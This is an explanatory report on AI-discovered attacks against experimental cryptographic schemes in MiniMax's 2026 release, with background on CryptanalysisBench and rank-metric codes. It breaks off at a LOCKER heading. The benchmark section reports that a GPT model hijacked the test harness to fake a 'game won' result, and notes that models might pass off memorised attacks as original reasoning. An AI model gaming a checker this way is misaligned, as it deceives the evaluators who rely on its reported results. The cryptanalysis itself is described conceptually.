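# The experimental cryptographic schemes broken in MiniMax's November 2026 AI cryptanalysis release

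## What MiniMax released and what it means to break a scheme

On 20 November 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax published a set of attacks on cryptographic schemes, with technical reports and code. MiniMax's Internal Model (MIM), an AI model the company has not released, found most of the attacks. The targets were old competition entries, recent research designs and public puzzles. None is a mainstream standard like those that protect web traffic or bank payments.

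MiniMax builds AI models for text, programming and video. VentureBeat says it stands out among Chinese AI companies for often releasing its models under permissive open-source licences. However, MiniMax has not released MIM publicly.

MiniMax published the research post on a Friday. The public announcement followed on its official account on the evening of Sunday 22 November, according to Yicai's *MiniMax披露内部模型密码分析成果* (2026). In *MiniMax Says Its Secret AI Model Cracked Cryptographic Puzzles*, Faisal (2026) counts eight reports with runnable code that MiniMax put on GitHub. The company says it notified the schemes' designers before publishing. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) explains that the findings came mainly from the model, and that the company's research team organised and checked them.

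The results fall into three groups. The first consists of attacks on former candidates in competitions that NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, held to choose new cryptographic standards. The second covers designs from recent research conferences and journals, along with a winner of a different competition. The third covers public challenge problems, which researchers publish so that others can measure how hard a scheme's underlying mathematics is. The post presents selected successes and, as Faisal points out, does not report how many schemes resisted attack, so the list of broken designs cannot be read as a success rate.

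This work is cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in the mathematics of a scheme. Designers publish how their schemes work and keep only the keys secret, so an attacker starts out knowing the full design. One reason to test an AI model on this kind of problem, according to MiniMax, is that a program either recovers the secret or does not, and a single mistake in the derivation or the code makes the whole attack fail.

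### What each type of scheme promises

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, often 256 bits. People use this value as a fingerprint, for example to check that a downloaded file matches the original. There are far more possible messages than fingerprints, so some messages must share one. The designer promises that nobody can find two such messages, called a collision, or work back from a fingerprint to a message that produces it. Collisions also threaten digital signatures, because signature schemes usually sign the fingerprint instead of the message. Someone who could produce two contracts with the same fingerprint could get a signature on one and attach it to the other.

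A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble data in blocks of fixed size, repeating a fairly simple step, called a round, many times. An attacker without the key should be unable to distinguish the output from random noise, even after seeing many inputs with their matching outputs, or choosing the inputs. The best-known block cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

Encryption alone does not stop tampering, so authenticated encryption adds a short tag to each encrypted message, and the recipient's software rejects any message whose tag does not match. The scheme is meant to stop outsiders from reading messages or creating new ones that the recipient will accept. A forgery is a message that passes the check even though nobody with the key made it.

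Digital signatures offer the second of these guarantees to everyone. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check a signature. Nobody without the private key should be able to produce a signature that passes. An attacker might forge signatures without learning the private key, or might recover it (or an equivalent key) and then sign anything.

A key encapsulation mechanism, or KEM, lets two parties who have never met agree on a shared secret. The sender uses the recipient's public key to wrap a fresh random value, and the recipient unwraps it with the private key. An eavesdropper who sees the public key and the wrapped value (the ciphertext) should learn nothing about the secret. Good KEMs are also meant to provide chosen-ciphertext security, which means the secret should stay hidden even if an attacker can send the recipient specially made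 ciphertexts and see how the recipient responds.

Real systems combine these parts. In *The McEliece cryptosystem*, a talk from March 2025, Bernstein describes the usual arrangement, in which public-key encryption carries a random session key and an authenticated cipher then encrypts the message under that key. In many systems, an authority also signs the server's public key so that clients know whom they are talking to. A failure in any one part can undo the protection of the rest.

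### Security claims in numbers

Designers usually state how much work an attacker should need as a power of two. A scheme with 128-bit security should take about 2^128 steps to break, or roughly 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker with a billion computers, each running a billion steps a second, would need around ten trillion years, several hundred times the age of the universe. With the same machines, 2^64 steps would take about 18 seconds. Each bit that an attack removes from the exponent halves the work, so the gap in bits between a safe scheme and a hopeless one is smaller than the step counts make it look.

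Security is calculated differently for hash functions. To find a message with one particular 256-bit fingerprint, an attacker would have to try about 2^256 messages. A collision is any two different messages with the same fingerprint. An attacker who hashes k messages can compare about k²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^256, so a match becomes likely once k reaches about 2^128. This is why designers claim only 128 bits of security against collisions for a good 256-bit hash function. If a collision can be found in less than a second, the function has practically no collision security.

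The large middle ground between these extremes consists of attacks that need less computation than the designers claimed but far more than anyone can perform. An attack that takes 2^100 steps against a 128-bit claim needs about 270 million times fewer steps than claimed, but the billion computers would still take some 40,000 years to complete it. Cryptographers regard such a claim as false, and users have lost some safety margin, but no message is at risk today. Classic McEliece, a KEM built on a scheme from the 1970s, is a recent case. Researchers now estimate that recovering its keys takes less computation than claimed, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advises against new deployments even though no practical attack exists (Ivezic, 2026, *Classic McEliece*).

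A practical attack is one that somebody has run to completion on real hardware. Most of MiniMax's headline results are of this type, which makes them easier to judge than an estimate of the resources an attack would need, but they still depend on conditions. A cryptographer quoted in Leiphone's *国产模型扎进 AI4S 深水区，几毫秒破译尘封18年密码学悬案* says a sound result must specify what the attacker can see, how many queries the attacker may make, and how much time, memory and data the attack takes. The attack must also work again when somebody else runs it. The word "broken" means little without the details of what the attacker can see and query, because a forgery that needs two encrypted messages is a very different threat from one that needs 2^60.

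### Five kinds of result

The most damaging kind of result is a break of the design at full parameters, the sizes and round counts that the designers proposed for real use. Correcting the code can't fix such a break because the fault is in the mathematics, so the designers must change the scheme, enlarge it until the attack becomes impractical, or abandon it. MiniMax reports practical full-parameter breaks of four former NIST candidates: the hash functions Waterfall-256 and Blender-256, and the post-quantum schemes LOCKER and ROLLO-I, which were designed to resist a future quantum computer that would defeat RSA and similar systems. The attacks on COLM, an authenticated-encryption scheme, and SBC-VOLE, a signature scheme, also target the design.

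A reduced-round attack works on a version of a cipher with fewer rounds than the designers specified. It leaves the full cipher unbroken but reduces the security margin, which is the number of rounds the full cipher has beyond those the best attack can break. Bernstein illustrates this with the cipher ChaCha, whose standard version has 20 rounds. Attacks that take much less computation than trying every key exist for 6 rounds, and none had reached 7 when he spoke. One cryptographer had nonetheless recommended an 8-round version to save energy. Bernstein thinks 8 rounds may well never be broken, but he does not call that margin comfortable, and he advises using the full 20 unless speed is a real problem.

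ARADI is the target of this kind in the MiniMax release. The US National Security Agency designed this 16-round cipher to encrypt computer memory. Mandal, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had already published a key-recovery attack on 12 rounds, which left a margin of four. That attack is only theoretical. A practical attack on fewer rounds can still be news because practical and theoretical attacks have separate records.

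Designers submit reference code with each scheme to show how it runs, and this code can contain mistakes that the design does not. In the signature scheme DRS, for instance, the mistake was a single mistyped operator. Correcting such a mistake restores whatever security the design had, so the designers' claim still stands, but the mistake harms anyone who copied the code. An exploited bug therefore shouldn't be counted as a broken design. According to MiniMax, earlier AI models had "broken" Blender-256 only by exploiting errors in its C program, whereas MIM found both those errors and collisions in the underlying construction.

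A challenge instance is usually much smaller than the sizes proposed for real use, and its creators expect somebody to solve it eventually. Each solution gives researchers a measurement for estimating how much computation the full-size problem would take. If the solver used a known method and the time matches existing estimates, the result doesn't weaken the security claim. If the time is far below those estimates, the estimates for larger sizes may need revising too. MiniMax's instances came from the McEliece challenge of the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi.

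The last kind is a faster version of an attack that somebody else discovered. A thousandfold speedup lowers a scheme's security by about ten bits, since 2^10 is 1,024, which matters much more for a small puzzle than for a scheme with dozens of bits to spare. A gain from better programming may also shrink or vanish at larger sizes, where memory becomes the limit. MiniMax's work on the signature scheme HAWK is of this kind. Anthropic, the American AI company, had published the underlying attack in July 2026. The Hacker News (2026) noted that Anthropic's public code ran only against HAWK-256, a smaller parameter set. The versions meant for real use are HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024.

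Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) needed similar distinctions in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*. AI agents generated and tested lines of attack, and a human researcher then decided whether the evidence amounted to a break, a defect or a "coverage gap". Eight published constructions failed at parameters or claims their designers had stated. Two further cases were defects in an assumption or in resource accounting, which the paper does not count as broken constructions. For three more targets, the agents found no attack, only a guarantee narrower than a casual reader would suppose. The paper backs each result with an exact witness, such as two messages that collide, and at least one control test. This seems to be the right standard for MiniMax's results as well, because anyone can quickly check a collision or a recovered key without trusting the model's reasoning or the company's account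 of it.

### How NIST competitions work

NIST has chosen several of the world's most widely used cryptographic standards through open competitions. It publishes its requirements, and teams from universities and companies submit a specification, reference code and a security claim. Anyone can attack the entries, and rival teams are often the most motivated to do so. After a year or more, NIST drops the weaker or slower designs, and the rest go into another round. In the contest for the SHA-3 hash standard, 51 designs entered the first round, 14 reached the second and five reached the final, and NIST picked Keccak in 2012. NIST writes a standard only after it has made such a choice. A "NIST candidate" is therefore a design that somebody submitted, which NIST has not necessarily endorsed.

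MiniMax took its NIST targets from CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark that draws on NIST's contests for AES, SHA-3, lightweight cryptography for small devices, and post-quantum cryptography. HAWK comes from a later NIST call for additional post-quantum signatures.

Bernstein counted 69 first-round submissions to the post-quantum competition in 2017, and researchers had broken 33 of them (48%) by March 2025, 21 during the first round and 12 later. The broken schemes include 36% of the 28 submissions that NIST selected for the second round in 2019. Bernstein is a designer of Classic McEliece and uses these figures to argue for cautious choices and for that system in particular, but the count does not depend on his argument. The attacks he counts are not necessarily all practical. He says that some finish in seconds, which implies that others do not.

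Of the 48 submissions that survived the first round, 25% have since been broken, compared with 36% of the group that NIST picked as most promising. The most likely explanation is that cryptanalysts concentrate on designs that might become standards and largely stop studying a scheme once NIST has dropped it. Many years without a practical attack are therefore weaker evidence of security for a scheme eliminated early than for a finalist. This matters for MiniMax's results because Waterfall-256 and Blender-256, both from 2008, never got past the first round of the SHA-3 contest. It would be a mistake to assume that cryptanalysts have worked on them steadily for 18 years.

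China's NGCC competition for new cryptographic algorithms shows how quickly researchers can now find flaws in candidates. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NGCC Round 1* that an AI-assisted search found bugs in the candidates' code on the first day, and that other researchers broke five of the designs outright on the second. By the third day, there were 104 public findings. New breaks of old candidates are therefore not surprising, but MiniMax's results stand out more because these schemes had no known practical attack and the new attacks run in seconds or minutes.

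### The targets

The table lists every scheme named in MiniMax's post and the coverage of it. The status column follows MiniMax for the NIST candidates and Ulusoy (2022) for COLM. Ulusoy's survey of earlier attacks already included forgeries, so MiniMax's forgery was not the first against COLM. The practical record of five rounds for ARADI comes from Leiphone. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the NIST process in July 2026, after Anthropic's attack, as *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) recounts.

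| Target | Type | Origin | Status before November 2026 | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall-256 | Hash function | NIST SHA-3 candidate | Theoretical attack only | Full-parameter break (collision) |
| Blender-256 | Hash function | NIST SHA-3 candidate | Code bugs known, no full-round collision | Full-parameter break (collision), plus code flaws |
| LOCKER | Public-key encryption / KEM | NIST post-quantum candidate | No practical attack at full parameters | Full-parameter break (shared secret recovered) |
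| ROLLO-I | KEM | NIST post-quantum candidate, round 2 | No practical attack at full parameters | Full-parameter break (key recovery) |
| DRS | Signature | NIST post-quantum candidate, round 1 | Bug unreported | Flaw in reference code (forgery) |
| RQC-128 | KEM | NIST post-quantum candidate, round 2 | Flaw unreported after two rounds of review | Flaw in reference code (plaintext recovery) |
| LAC-128 | KEM | NIST post-quantum candidate, round 2 | Flaw unreported after two rounds of review | Flaw in reference code (loss of chosen-ciphertext security) |
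| KCL | KEM | NIST post-quantum candidate | Bug unreported | Flaw in reference code |
| LEDAkem | KEM | NIST post-quantum candidate | Bug unreported | Flaw in reference code |
| QC-MDPC KEM | KEM | NIST post-quantum candidate | Bug unreported | Flaw in reference code |
| ISAP | Authenticated encryption | NIST lightweight finalist | Bug unreported | Flaw in reference code |
| Shamash | Authenticated encryption | NIST lightweight candidate | Bug unreported | Flaw in reference code |
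| REMUS-N1 | Authenticated encryption | NIST lightweight candidate | Bug unreported | Flaw in reference code |
| ForkAE | Authenticated encryption | NIST lightweight candidate | Bug unreported | Flaw in reference code |
| COLM | Authenticated encryption | Winner in the CAESAR competition | Forgery attacks already published | Break of the design (forgery) |
| SBC-VOLE | Signature | ASIACRYPT 2025 paper | Peer-reviewed research design | Break of the design (key recovery) |
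| ARADI | Block cipher | US National Security Agency, 2024 | 12 of 16 rounds attacked on paper, 5 in practice | Reduced-round attack |
| TII McEliece challenge | Public-key puzzles | Technology Innovation Institute | Many instances without a published solution | Solved challenge instances, faster solver |
| HAWK | Signature | NIST additional-signatures candidate, round 3 | Attack published, designers had withdrawn it | Faster version of a known attack |

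NIST chose none of these schemes as a standard. IT之家's *MiniMax 利用最新内部模型破解多个密码学前沿方案，刷新国际挑战赛纪录* (2026) reported MiniMax's statement that its findings do not affect the security of current mainstream standards such as AES, RSA and SHA-256. TechNode interprets the published work the same way. There is good technical reason to accept this, because an attack typically exploits some regularity peculiar to one design. SHA-256 mixes its data differently from Waterfall-256, so a shortcut for attacking Waterfall-256 does not help against SHA-256.

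People do use the McEliece system. Bernstein lists Mullvad's VPN service and Crypto4A's hardware security modules among the products that rely on it. The challenge instances that MIM solved are much smaller than the keys in such products, so the solutions do not expose those products' users, but they do inform estimates of how large the keys should be.

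## The benchmark behind the NIST results

Thirteen of the nineteen targets in the table also appear in CryptanalysisBench, a public test of whether AI models can break cryptographic schemes. Researchers at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and universities in Israel and Germany released it in July 2026. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) describes 191 tasks, each about one scheme. All but eight of the schemes come from past NIST competitions.

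Tier 1 of the benchmark holds 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 holds 142 schemes for which, with four exceptions, the researchers could find no published practical attack. Seven of the 142 form a separate challenge set of production-strength ciphers such as AES and ChaCha, and the other 135 are former NIST candidates.

Most full-strength schemes are probably too hard to break, so the researchers also made three weakened versions of the Tier 2 schemes, for example by cutting rounds or shortening keys. They aimed for versions that would take between 2^30 and 2^80 operations to break. For the challenge ciphers, they chose round counts at which the best known attack is only theoretical. For AES, this is 7 of the 10 rounds, where that attack takes about 2^99 steps.

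### How a model wins a task

The model gets a Linux environment with the scheme's complete C source code and instructions for the test. A separate environment holds the secret keys and answers only the requests that the scheme's security definition allows. For instance, the model might be able to request decryptions of any ciphertext except the one it is trying to read. The model chooses a goal, such as recovering the key, forging a message or finding a collision, and writes a program that achieves it without further help. In the main runs, models had two hours to develop an attack, and the finished program had another two hours to run. The models could download software but could not look up the scheme or attacks on it.

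The benchmark then reruns the program against fresh secrets. For some goals, the attacker only has to tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains. A guesser would be right half the time, so the program must win at least 17 of 20 games, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 tries. Each model made two attempts at every task, and one success was enough.

These checks are strict but not foolproof. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that ran the game and produced a fake "game won" message, which the checker accepted. The checker also cannot distinguish a design flaw from a coding mistake, since either lets the attack program win, so Fluri and colleagues had to read the models' working records to tell them apart.

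### What earlier models scored

The July paper tested three of Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weights model GLM-5.2. The full-strength counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Tier 1 (of 49) | Tier 2, full strength (of 135) | Tier 2, broken in at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
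| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 61 |

Leiphone reports that the strongest models of the time could solve only 6 to 12 Tier 2 tasks. The paper gives the same numbers, but as the range across all five models at full strength, the best of which scored 12. Two other models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, have no scores because their safeguards blocked the tests.

The five models broke 14 schemes at full strength, but only two of them because of a flaw in the design. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently recovered the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an authenticated-encryption scheme, after two queries. Mythos 5 also recovered the secret key of KINDI, a post-quantum KEM, which exposed an error in its designers' published proof that it resists chosen-ciphertext attacks.

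The specifications of two more schemes, LIMA and DAGS, omitted a necessary safeguard, so a programmer could follow them exactly and still write insecure code. The remaining ten were broken through mistakes in their reference code. Readers could easily take "12 schemes broken" to mean something more serious.

When the researchers gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, its full-strength total rose from 12 to 21, although most of the additional wins again came from faulty code.

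### Could the models have memorised the attacks?

Nearly every Tier 1 attack has been public for years, so a model may reproduce a known attack from its training data. The benchmark instructs models not to rely on memory, but that instruction could also lead them to present a memorized attack as their own reasoning. While attacking one scheme, Mythos 5 noted that known attacks existed but that it "must work from first principles".

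To check whether the models were recalling published attacks, the researchers tested six of them on AIMer, a signature scheme. An efficient attack on AIMer appeared in May 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. None of the models reproduced that attack, but four recovered the secret with simpler methods that needed more data. This suggests real ability rather than recall, though it is only one case.

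In another experiment, the researchers gave three models a description of the known attack on each Tier 1 scheme. Opus 4.8 rose from 36 wins to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40, and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. They conclude that implementing an attack is harder for the models than knowing it. Mythos 5 may also have gained little because it already remembered many of the papers.

MiniMax cites the need to separate reasoning from memorised papers. Testing MIM on Tier 2 mostly does this, because there is usually no working attack to remember. A model could still remember a theoretical attack and make it practical, which would be a new result but a less independent one. The July paper also lists Blender and LOCKER among the schemes with faulty code, so a model trained after July could have had a hint about where to look.

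### What MiniMax reports about its own run

MiniMax says it evaluated MIM on Tier 2 with "the same setup as the original paper", but the paper used both a two-hour and a sixteen-hour limit, so it is unclear which applied to MIM. Among its NIST examples, the company describes only the Waterfall attack as the product of a "blind run", presumably one in which the model could not see earlier attacks. Leiphone writes that MIM received no hints, only public papers and reference code. If those papers included earlier cryptanalysis, MIM had more help than the benchmark allows, though the difference is minor if they were only the designers' specifications.

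MiniMax gives examples of its successes but no total. Leiphone says MiniMax exceeded July's upper limit, but gives no score for MIM to compare with the old ones.

The names in the post give a rough minimum for the number of tasks MIM solved. MIM broke the designs of three benchmark tasks, Waterfall, Blender and LOCKER, and found faults in the code of ten others. ROLLO-I does not count because the benchmark has no ROLLO task, only tasks for the three submissions that merged into it. If all ten code faults were serious enough to win a game, MIM solved at least 13 of the 135 tasks. Mythos 5 solved 12 with two hours per task and 21 with sixteen. MIM's real total may well be higher, but the published examples do not establish that it is the better model on the full benchmark.

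MIM's record on designs is more impressive. It broke the designs of three full-strength schemes, one more than all five models together in the main July runs. The benchmark's scoring would hide much of this progress. A second attack on the same scheme adds nothing to the score, even if it is the first to break the underlying mathematics, and earlier models had already "broken" Blender and LOCKER through bugs. Mythos 5 had also broken weakened versions of Waterfall, including the hardest of these.

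### What the unbroken schemes can tell us

MiniMax's list gives very little information about the 120 or so candidates it omits, so their designers can't cite it as evidence of strength. MIM may have failed to find a weakness in them, found one but run out of time, or succeeded without MiniMax choosing the result as an example.

Even a complete list of failures would be weak evidence. Given sixteen hours per task instead of two, Mythos 5 succeeded on 57 Tier 2 tasks it had previously failed (counting weakened versions separately). In about 49 of these, it had already found the weakness in the shorter run and only lacked the time to turn it into a working attack. It also failed 12 tasks that it had solved in the shorter run, which the researchers attribute to chance. It is hard to learn much from a failure without knowing how long the model worked, how many attempts it made and how far it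 got.

The label "no known practical attack" is similarly ambiguous. Tier 2 includes Serpent and Twofish, AES finalists that cryptographers have known since 1998. It also includes many designs that did not get past the first round of their contests, as was the case for 37 of the benchmark's 50 SHA-3 entries. Fluri and colleagues think it plausible that some of these neglected designs have practical attacks that nobody has looked for, or that techniques invented since would now work against them.

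Leiphone says the Tier 2 schemes have survived years of strict public review by the world's top cryptographers. That is reasonable for a finalist but misleading for schemes that dropped out early, such as Waterfall or Blender. A practical break of a neglected scheme shows that a model can find a serious flaw without being told where it is, but not that it would beat experts who had spent years on the same scheme.

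There is also no reason to think a score of 135 is attainable. Some of these schemes may have no practical attack, in which case no model or human could break them within the time limit.

This kind of search is still useful for neglected ciphers. Anthropic argues that many ciphers protecting modern systems have received less scrutiny than they deserve, and that AI models could now examine them. Specialists have little incentive to study a design that lost a contest in 2008, and running a model for a few hours costs far less than their time.

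### Results that prove themselves

Anyone can check a collision by hashing the two messages, or a recovered key by trying it on a ciphertext. An attack that would take 2^99 steps can't be tested by running it, so reviewers have to follow the argument and check every estimate of time, memory and success probability. A single wrong assumption can invalidate the overall estimate.

Anthropic's work shows how much harder it is to check an attack that can't be run. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, took about a week to devise an improved attack on 7-round AES. The attack requires encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody can run it. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The company was much more confident in an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a lightweight cipher, because it could pick a random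 key and watch the program recover it within a few hours.

CryptanalysisBench accepts only attacks that run, which makes its scores reliable but leaves out a large part of cryptanalysis. Fluri and colleagues suggest that a future version could score theoretical attacks by having models write formal proofs that a computer can check.

Although a valid collision is self-certifying, it doesn't show whether the fault lies in the design or the program unless the program matches the specification. It also doesn't show whether anyone had found the attack before, or how much of the work the model did. Readers have to rely on the people who ran the experiment for these points.

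### What the researchers did

MiniMax says its team organised and checked the findings. TechNode says, more cautiously, that the model "helped discover" the attacks. Both accounts could be true whether the researchers barely intervened or often steered the model.

The benchmark allows no human help during a run, so if MiniMax followed this rule, MIM found its initial attacks alone. Some of the published work must have gone beyond the benchmark, though, because ROLLO-I is not one of its tasks. MiniMax also says MIM attacked LOCKER after the buffer bugs in the scheme's code had been patched. The benchmark leaves the submitted code unchanged and would have counted a win through a bug. Either the researchers or the model rightly decided that such a win was not enough.

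According to Anthropic's account of its AES work, Claude at first made no serious attempt because it considered better attacks on AES impossible. A researcher told it that models need a good amount of prompting, then moved it from attacking 6 rounds of the cipher to attacking 7. Over the next three days the researcher sent three substantive messages, and in one of them refused Claude's request to switch to an easier cipher. The mathematics came from Claude, but it would probably have given up without those messages. Anthropic's HAWK attack also had occasional human guidance. Each project cost about $100,000 in computing.

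## Full-strength breaks of four former NIST candidates

MIM broke four former NIST candidates at the sizes their designers proposed. Two are hash functions from 2008, Waterfall-256 and Blender-256, and two are post-quantum schemes, LOCKER from 2017 and ROLLO-I from 2019. NIST rejected all of them years ago. Well before November 2026, researchers had disproved the security claims of at least three by publishing attacks that took less work than the claims allowed. MIM's attacks run in seconds on ordinary hardware.

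### Waterfall-256

Bob Hattersley submitted Waterfall to SHA-3, NIST's contest for a general-purpose hash function to use alongside SHA-256 and its relatives. NIST asked every team for four output lengths (224, 256, 384 and 512 bits). It also wanted finding a collision to take about as much work as the generic search that works against any hash function, which takes 2^128 trials for a 256-bit output.

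MiniMax reports that MIM found collisions at all output lengths in 0.045 seconds on a single processor core. Leiphone reports that the fastest pair took 3.5 milliseconds and that a more reliable version of the program takes just under 0.05 seconds. It says the function is weak because certain patterns of change in the message do not spread through its internal mixing as they should.

A core that runs a billion steps a second completes about 45 million steps, or roughly 2^25, in 0.045 seconds. It would need around 10^22 years to complete 2^128 steps. Hashing one message takes many steps, so the real gap is wider. The longer outputs were meant to be far stronger, with 2^256 trials expected at 512 bits, but MiniMax's figure covers those too, so choosing a longer output would not have prevented the attack.

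MiniMax calls this the first practical collision attack on Waterfall and says that earlier work was purely theoretical and produced no colliding pair. The claim has some independent support, because Fluri and colleagues knew of published practical attacks on only four Tier 2 schemes, and neither Waterfall nor Blender is among them. A search across so many schemes could still have missed an obscure result.

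Hattersley conceded during the first round of the contest that Waterfall was broken, and withdrew it. Leiphone nevertheless presents it as an 18-year-old cold case that nobody had really cracked.

There were also signs that a practical attack might be feasible. Claude Mythos 5 had already broken the hardest weakened version, which was meant to take 2^60 to 2^80 operations, and Fluri and colleagues counted that result as genuine cryptanalysis rather than a side effect of how they had weakened the function. Practical attacks had long since broken several other entries from the same round, including Boole, EnRUPT and Khichidi-1. In Khichidi-1, the value carried from one message block to the next shrinks to a single 32-bit word.

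Waterfall's claimed collision resistance is completely broken. A hash function should also prevent anyone from working back from a fingerprint to a message, and MiniMax reports no attack on that property. One property can fail without the other. For example, collisions in the old hash function MD5 have been practical since 2004, but nobody has yet found a practical way to reverse it. The lack of a reported reversal attack is no reason to trust Waterfall for any purpose, since its own designer gave up on it.

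MiniMax's post does not say how much of the colliding messages an attacker can choose. Any two messages with the same fingerprint refute the claim, even if both are gibberish, but an attacker who wants to swap one readable contract for another needs more control over the messages' content.

### Blender-256

Colin Bradbury submitted Blender to the same contest. MiniMax says MIM found collisions in the full function in 0.36 to 2.3 seconds on one core. That is 8 to 50 times slower than the Waterfall attack, but at a billion steps a second, even the slowest run would take only about 2^31 steps.

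Blender's reference code complicates the result. MiniMax says earlier models had exploited only "64-bit word-size bugs" in the C program. These bugs probably arise because some C number types are 32 bits on older machines and 64 bits on newer ones, so code from 2008 can behave differently on a modern computer. A program with such a bug computes a different function from the one in the specification, so two messages that collide in the program might not collide in Blender itself.

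Anyone can easily check that MIM's collisions do not depend on those bugs, because NIST required every team to submit test values with its code. The check is to correct the program until it reproduces Blender's values and then hash the two messages. If they still collide, the fault is in the design.

The company also says that Blender's full-round collision resistance "had remained unbroken since submission", which is true only in the sense that nobody had produced a colliding pair. In early 2009 the Czech cryptographer Vlastimil Klíma published a theoretical collision attack on the full function at every output length. It takes roughly ten times as many steps as finding a collision in an ideal hash function of half the length. For Blender-256 that is 10 × 2^64, or about 2^67, compared with the claimed 2^128.

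Klíma's attack needs a great deal of memory, and its steps alone would take a single core nearly 6,000 years. There is no sign that anyone ran it, so MIM seems to deserve credit for the first practical collisions. MIM also cut the number of steps from 2^67 to about 2^31. But it didn't overturn the scheme's security claim after 18 years, because that claim had lasted only a few months.

Blender is also weaker than Waterfall against attempts to find a message that matches a given fingerprint. Klíma's method can also find such messages with about the same amount of work, whereas a sound 256-bit function should require 2^256 trials. MiniMax does not report making this attack practical.

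### Counting errors by rank

LOCKER and ROLLO are based on error-correcting codes. A code is a set of valid words with enough redundancy that a receiver can repair a damaged one. In code-based encryption, the sender damages a word on purpose, and the recipient uses a secret description of the code to repair it easily. An eavesdropper sees what looks like a random code and has to solve the general decoding problem, which cryptographers believe is hard for well-chosen parameters.

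The McEliece system measures an error by the number of wrong positions, while rank-metric schemes measure it by rank. In these schemes, each symbol in a word is a string of bits, and writing an error's strings side by side as columns gives a table of zeros and ones. The rank is the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be built by adding columns together. For example, an error that adds the same string to every symbol of a 94-symbol word has 94 wrong positions, the maximum, but its rank is 1 because all its columns are identical.

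*Improvements of Algebraic Attacks for solving the Rank Decoding and MinRank problems* (Bardet, Bros and colleagues, 2020) defines the decoding problem with four numbers. Symbols have m bits, words have n symbols, k independent words generate the code, and the error has rank at most r. Given the code and a damaged word y, the attacker must find a valid word c and an error e of rank at most r such that y = c + e.

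In the attacked version of ROLLO-I-128, m is 79, n is 94, k is 47 and r is 5. The error is therefore a table of 79 by 94 bits in which every column is a combination of the same five columns. There are more than 2^370 essentially different choices for those five, so an attacker can't try them all and needs a shortcut.

Rank-metric schemes appeal to designers because their keys are small. With the larger ROLLO-I parameters that Bardet and colleagues suggested in 2020, public keys are 757 to 1,454 bytes, while the smallest Classic McEliece public key is 261,120 bytes.

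The first rank-metric cryptosystem, from 1991, is called GPT after its inventors Gabidulin, Paramonov and Tretjakov. It hid a highly structured code, and attackers used that structure to break it. *RQC revisited and more cryptanalysis for Rank-based Cryptography* (2022) compares this with McEliece variants built on similarly structured codes, most of which researchers have also broken. In 2013 Gaborit, Murat, Ruatta and Zémor proposed low-rank parity-check codes, which have much less structure to hide. Both LOCKER and ROLLO-I use them. With these codes, an attacker who cannot find the hidden structure has to solve the decoding problem itself.

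There are two families of attack on that problem. Combinatorial attacks, which date from the late 1990s, guess part of the error and test the guess. Algebraic attacks, which appeared about ten years later, write the unknown error as a system of equations and solve it. The long-held but mistaken view that combinatorial attacks were more dangerous did serious harm to ROLLO.

### The designers break their own scheme

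Nicolas Aragon, Philippe Gaborit and six colleagues submitted LOCKER to NIST in November 2017 as a public-key encryption scheme. They also submitted a sister scheme, LAKE, for key exchange. After the first round, they merged both with a third design, Ouroboros-R, to form ROLLO. *Revisiting Algebraic Attacks on MinRank and on the Rank Decoding Problem* (2022) dates ROLLO's second-round submission to March 2019. ROLLO-I descends from LAKE and ROLLO-II from LOCKER, so MIM's two targets are related but distinct schemes.

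The ROLLO team proposed parameter sets with claimed security levels of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Earlier research had suggested that algebraic attacks were ineffective at such sizes. In October 2019, *An Algebraic Attack on Rank Metric Code-Based Cryptosystems* showed otherwise, with an attack on ROLLO-I-256 that would take about 2^200 operations. Four months later, Bardet and colleagues reduced the operation counts much further.

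| Scheme | Claim (bits) | Best attack, 2019 | Best attack, early 2020 | Attack on the suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROLLO-I-128 | 128 | 117 | 71 | 180 |
| ROLLO-I-192 | 192 | 144 | 87 | 197 |
| ROLLO-I-256 | 256 | 197 | 151 | 283 |

Bardet and colleagues calculated all the figures, which are powers of two. The last column gives the fastest attack they knew of on the larger sizes they proposed.

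Some of ROLLO's designers took part in the attacks on it. Four of the seven people behind the 2019 attack were on the ROLLO team, as were three of the eight behind the 2020 one. Two others in the 2020 group, Ray Perlner and Daniel Smith-Tone, worked at NIST. More than six years before MiniMax's announcement, the 2020 group concluded that ROLLO's parameters "are broken and need to be changed".

Security collapsed because successive algebraic attacks needed less computation. The computation required depends on the number of ways to choose r items from a collection. Before 2019, the collection's size grew with n². The 2019 attack reduced this to n^1.5, and the 2020 attack to n. The method works best when there are at least as many independent equations as unknowns. ROLLO-I-128 had nearly twice as many equations as the attack required, and ROLLO-I-192 had just enough. ROLLO-I-256 kept more of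 its strength because it had too few.

Even so, nobody could run the 2020 attack on the real sizes. For ROLLO-I-128, the paper's formula implies about 34 million equations in 33 million unknowns, which would fill about 140 terabytes as a full table of bits. The researchers ran smaller instances and checked that the running times matched their formula. An attack of 2^71 steps is within reach of a very well-funded attacker, but a single core doing a billion steps a second would need about 75,000 years.

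### LOCKER

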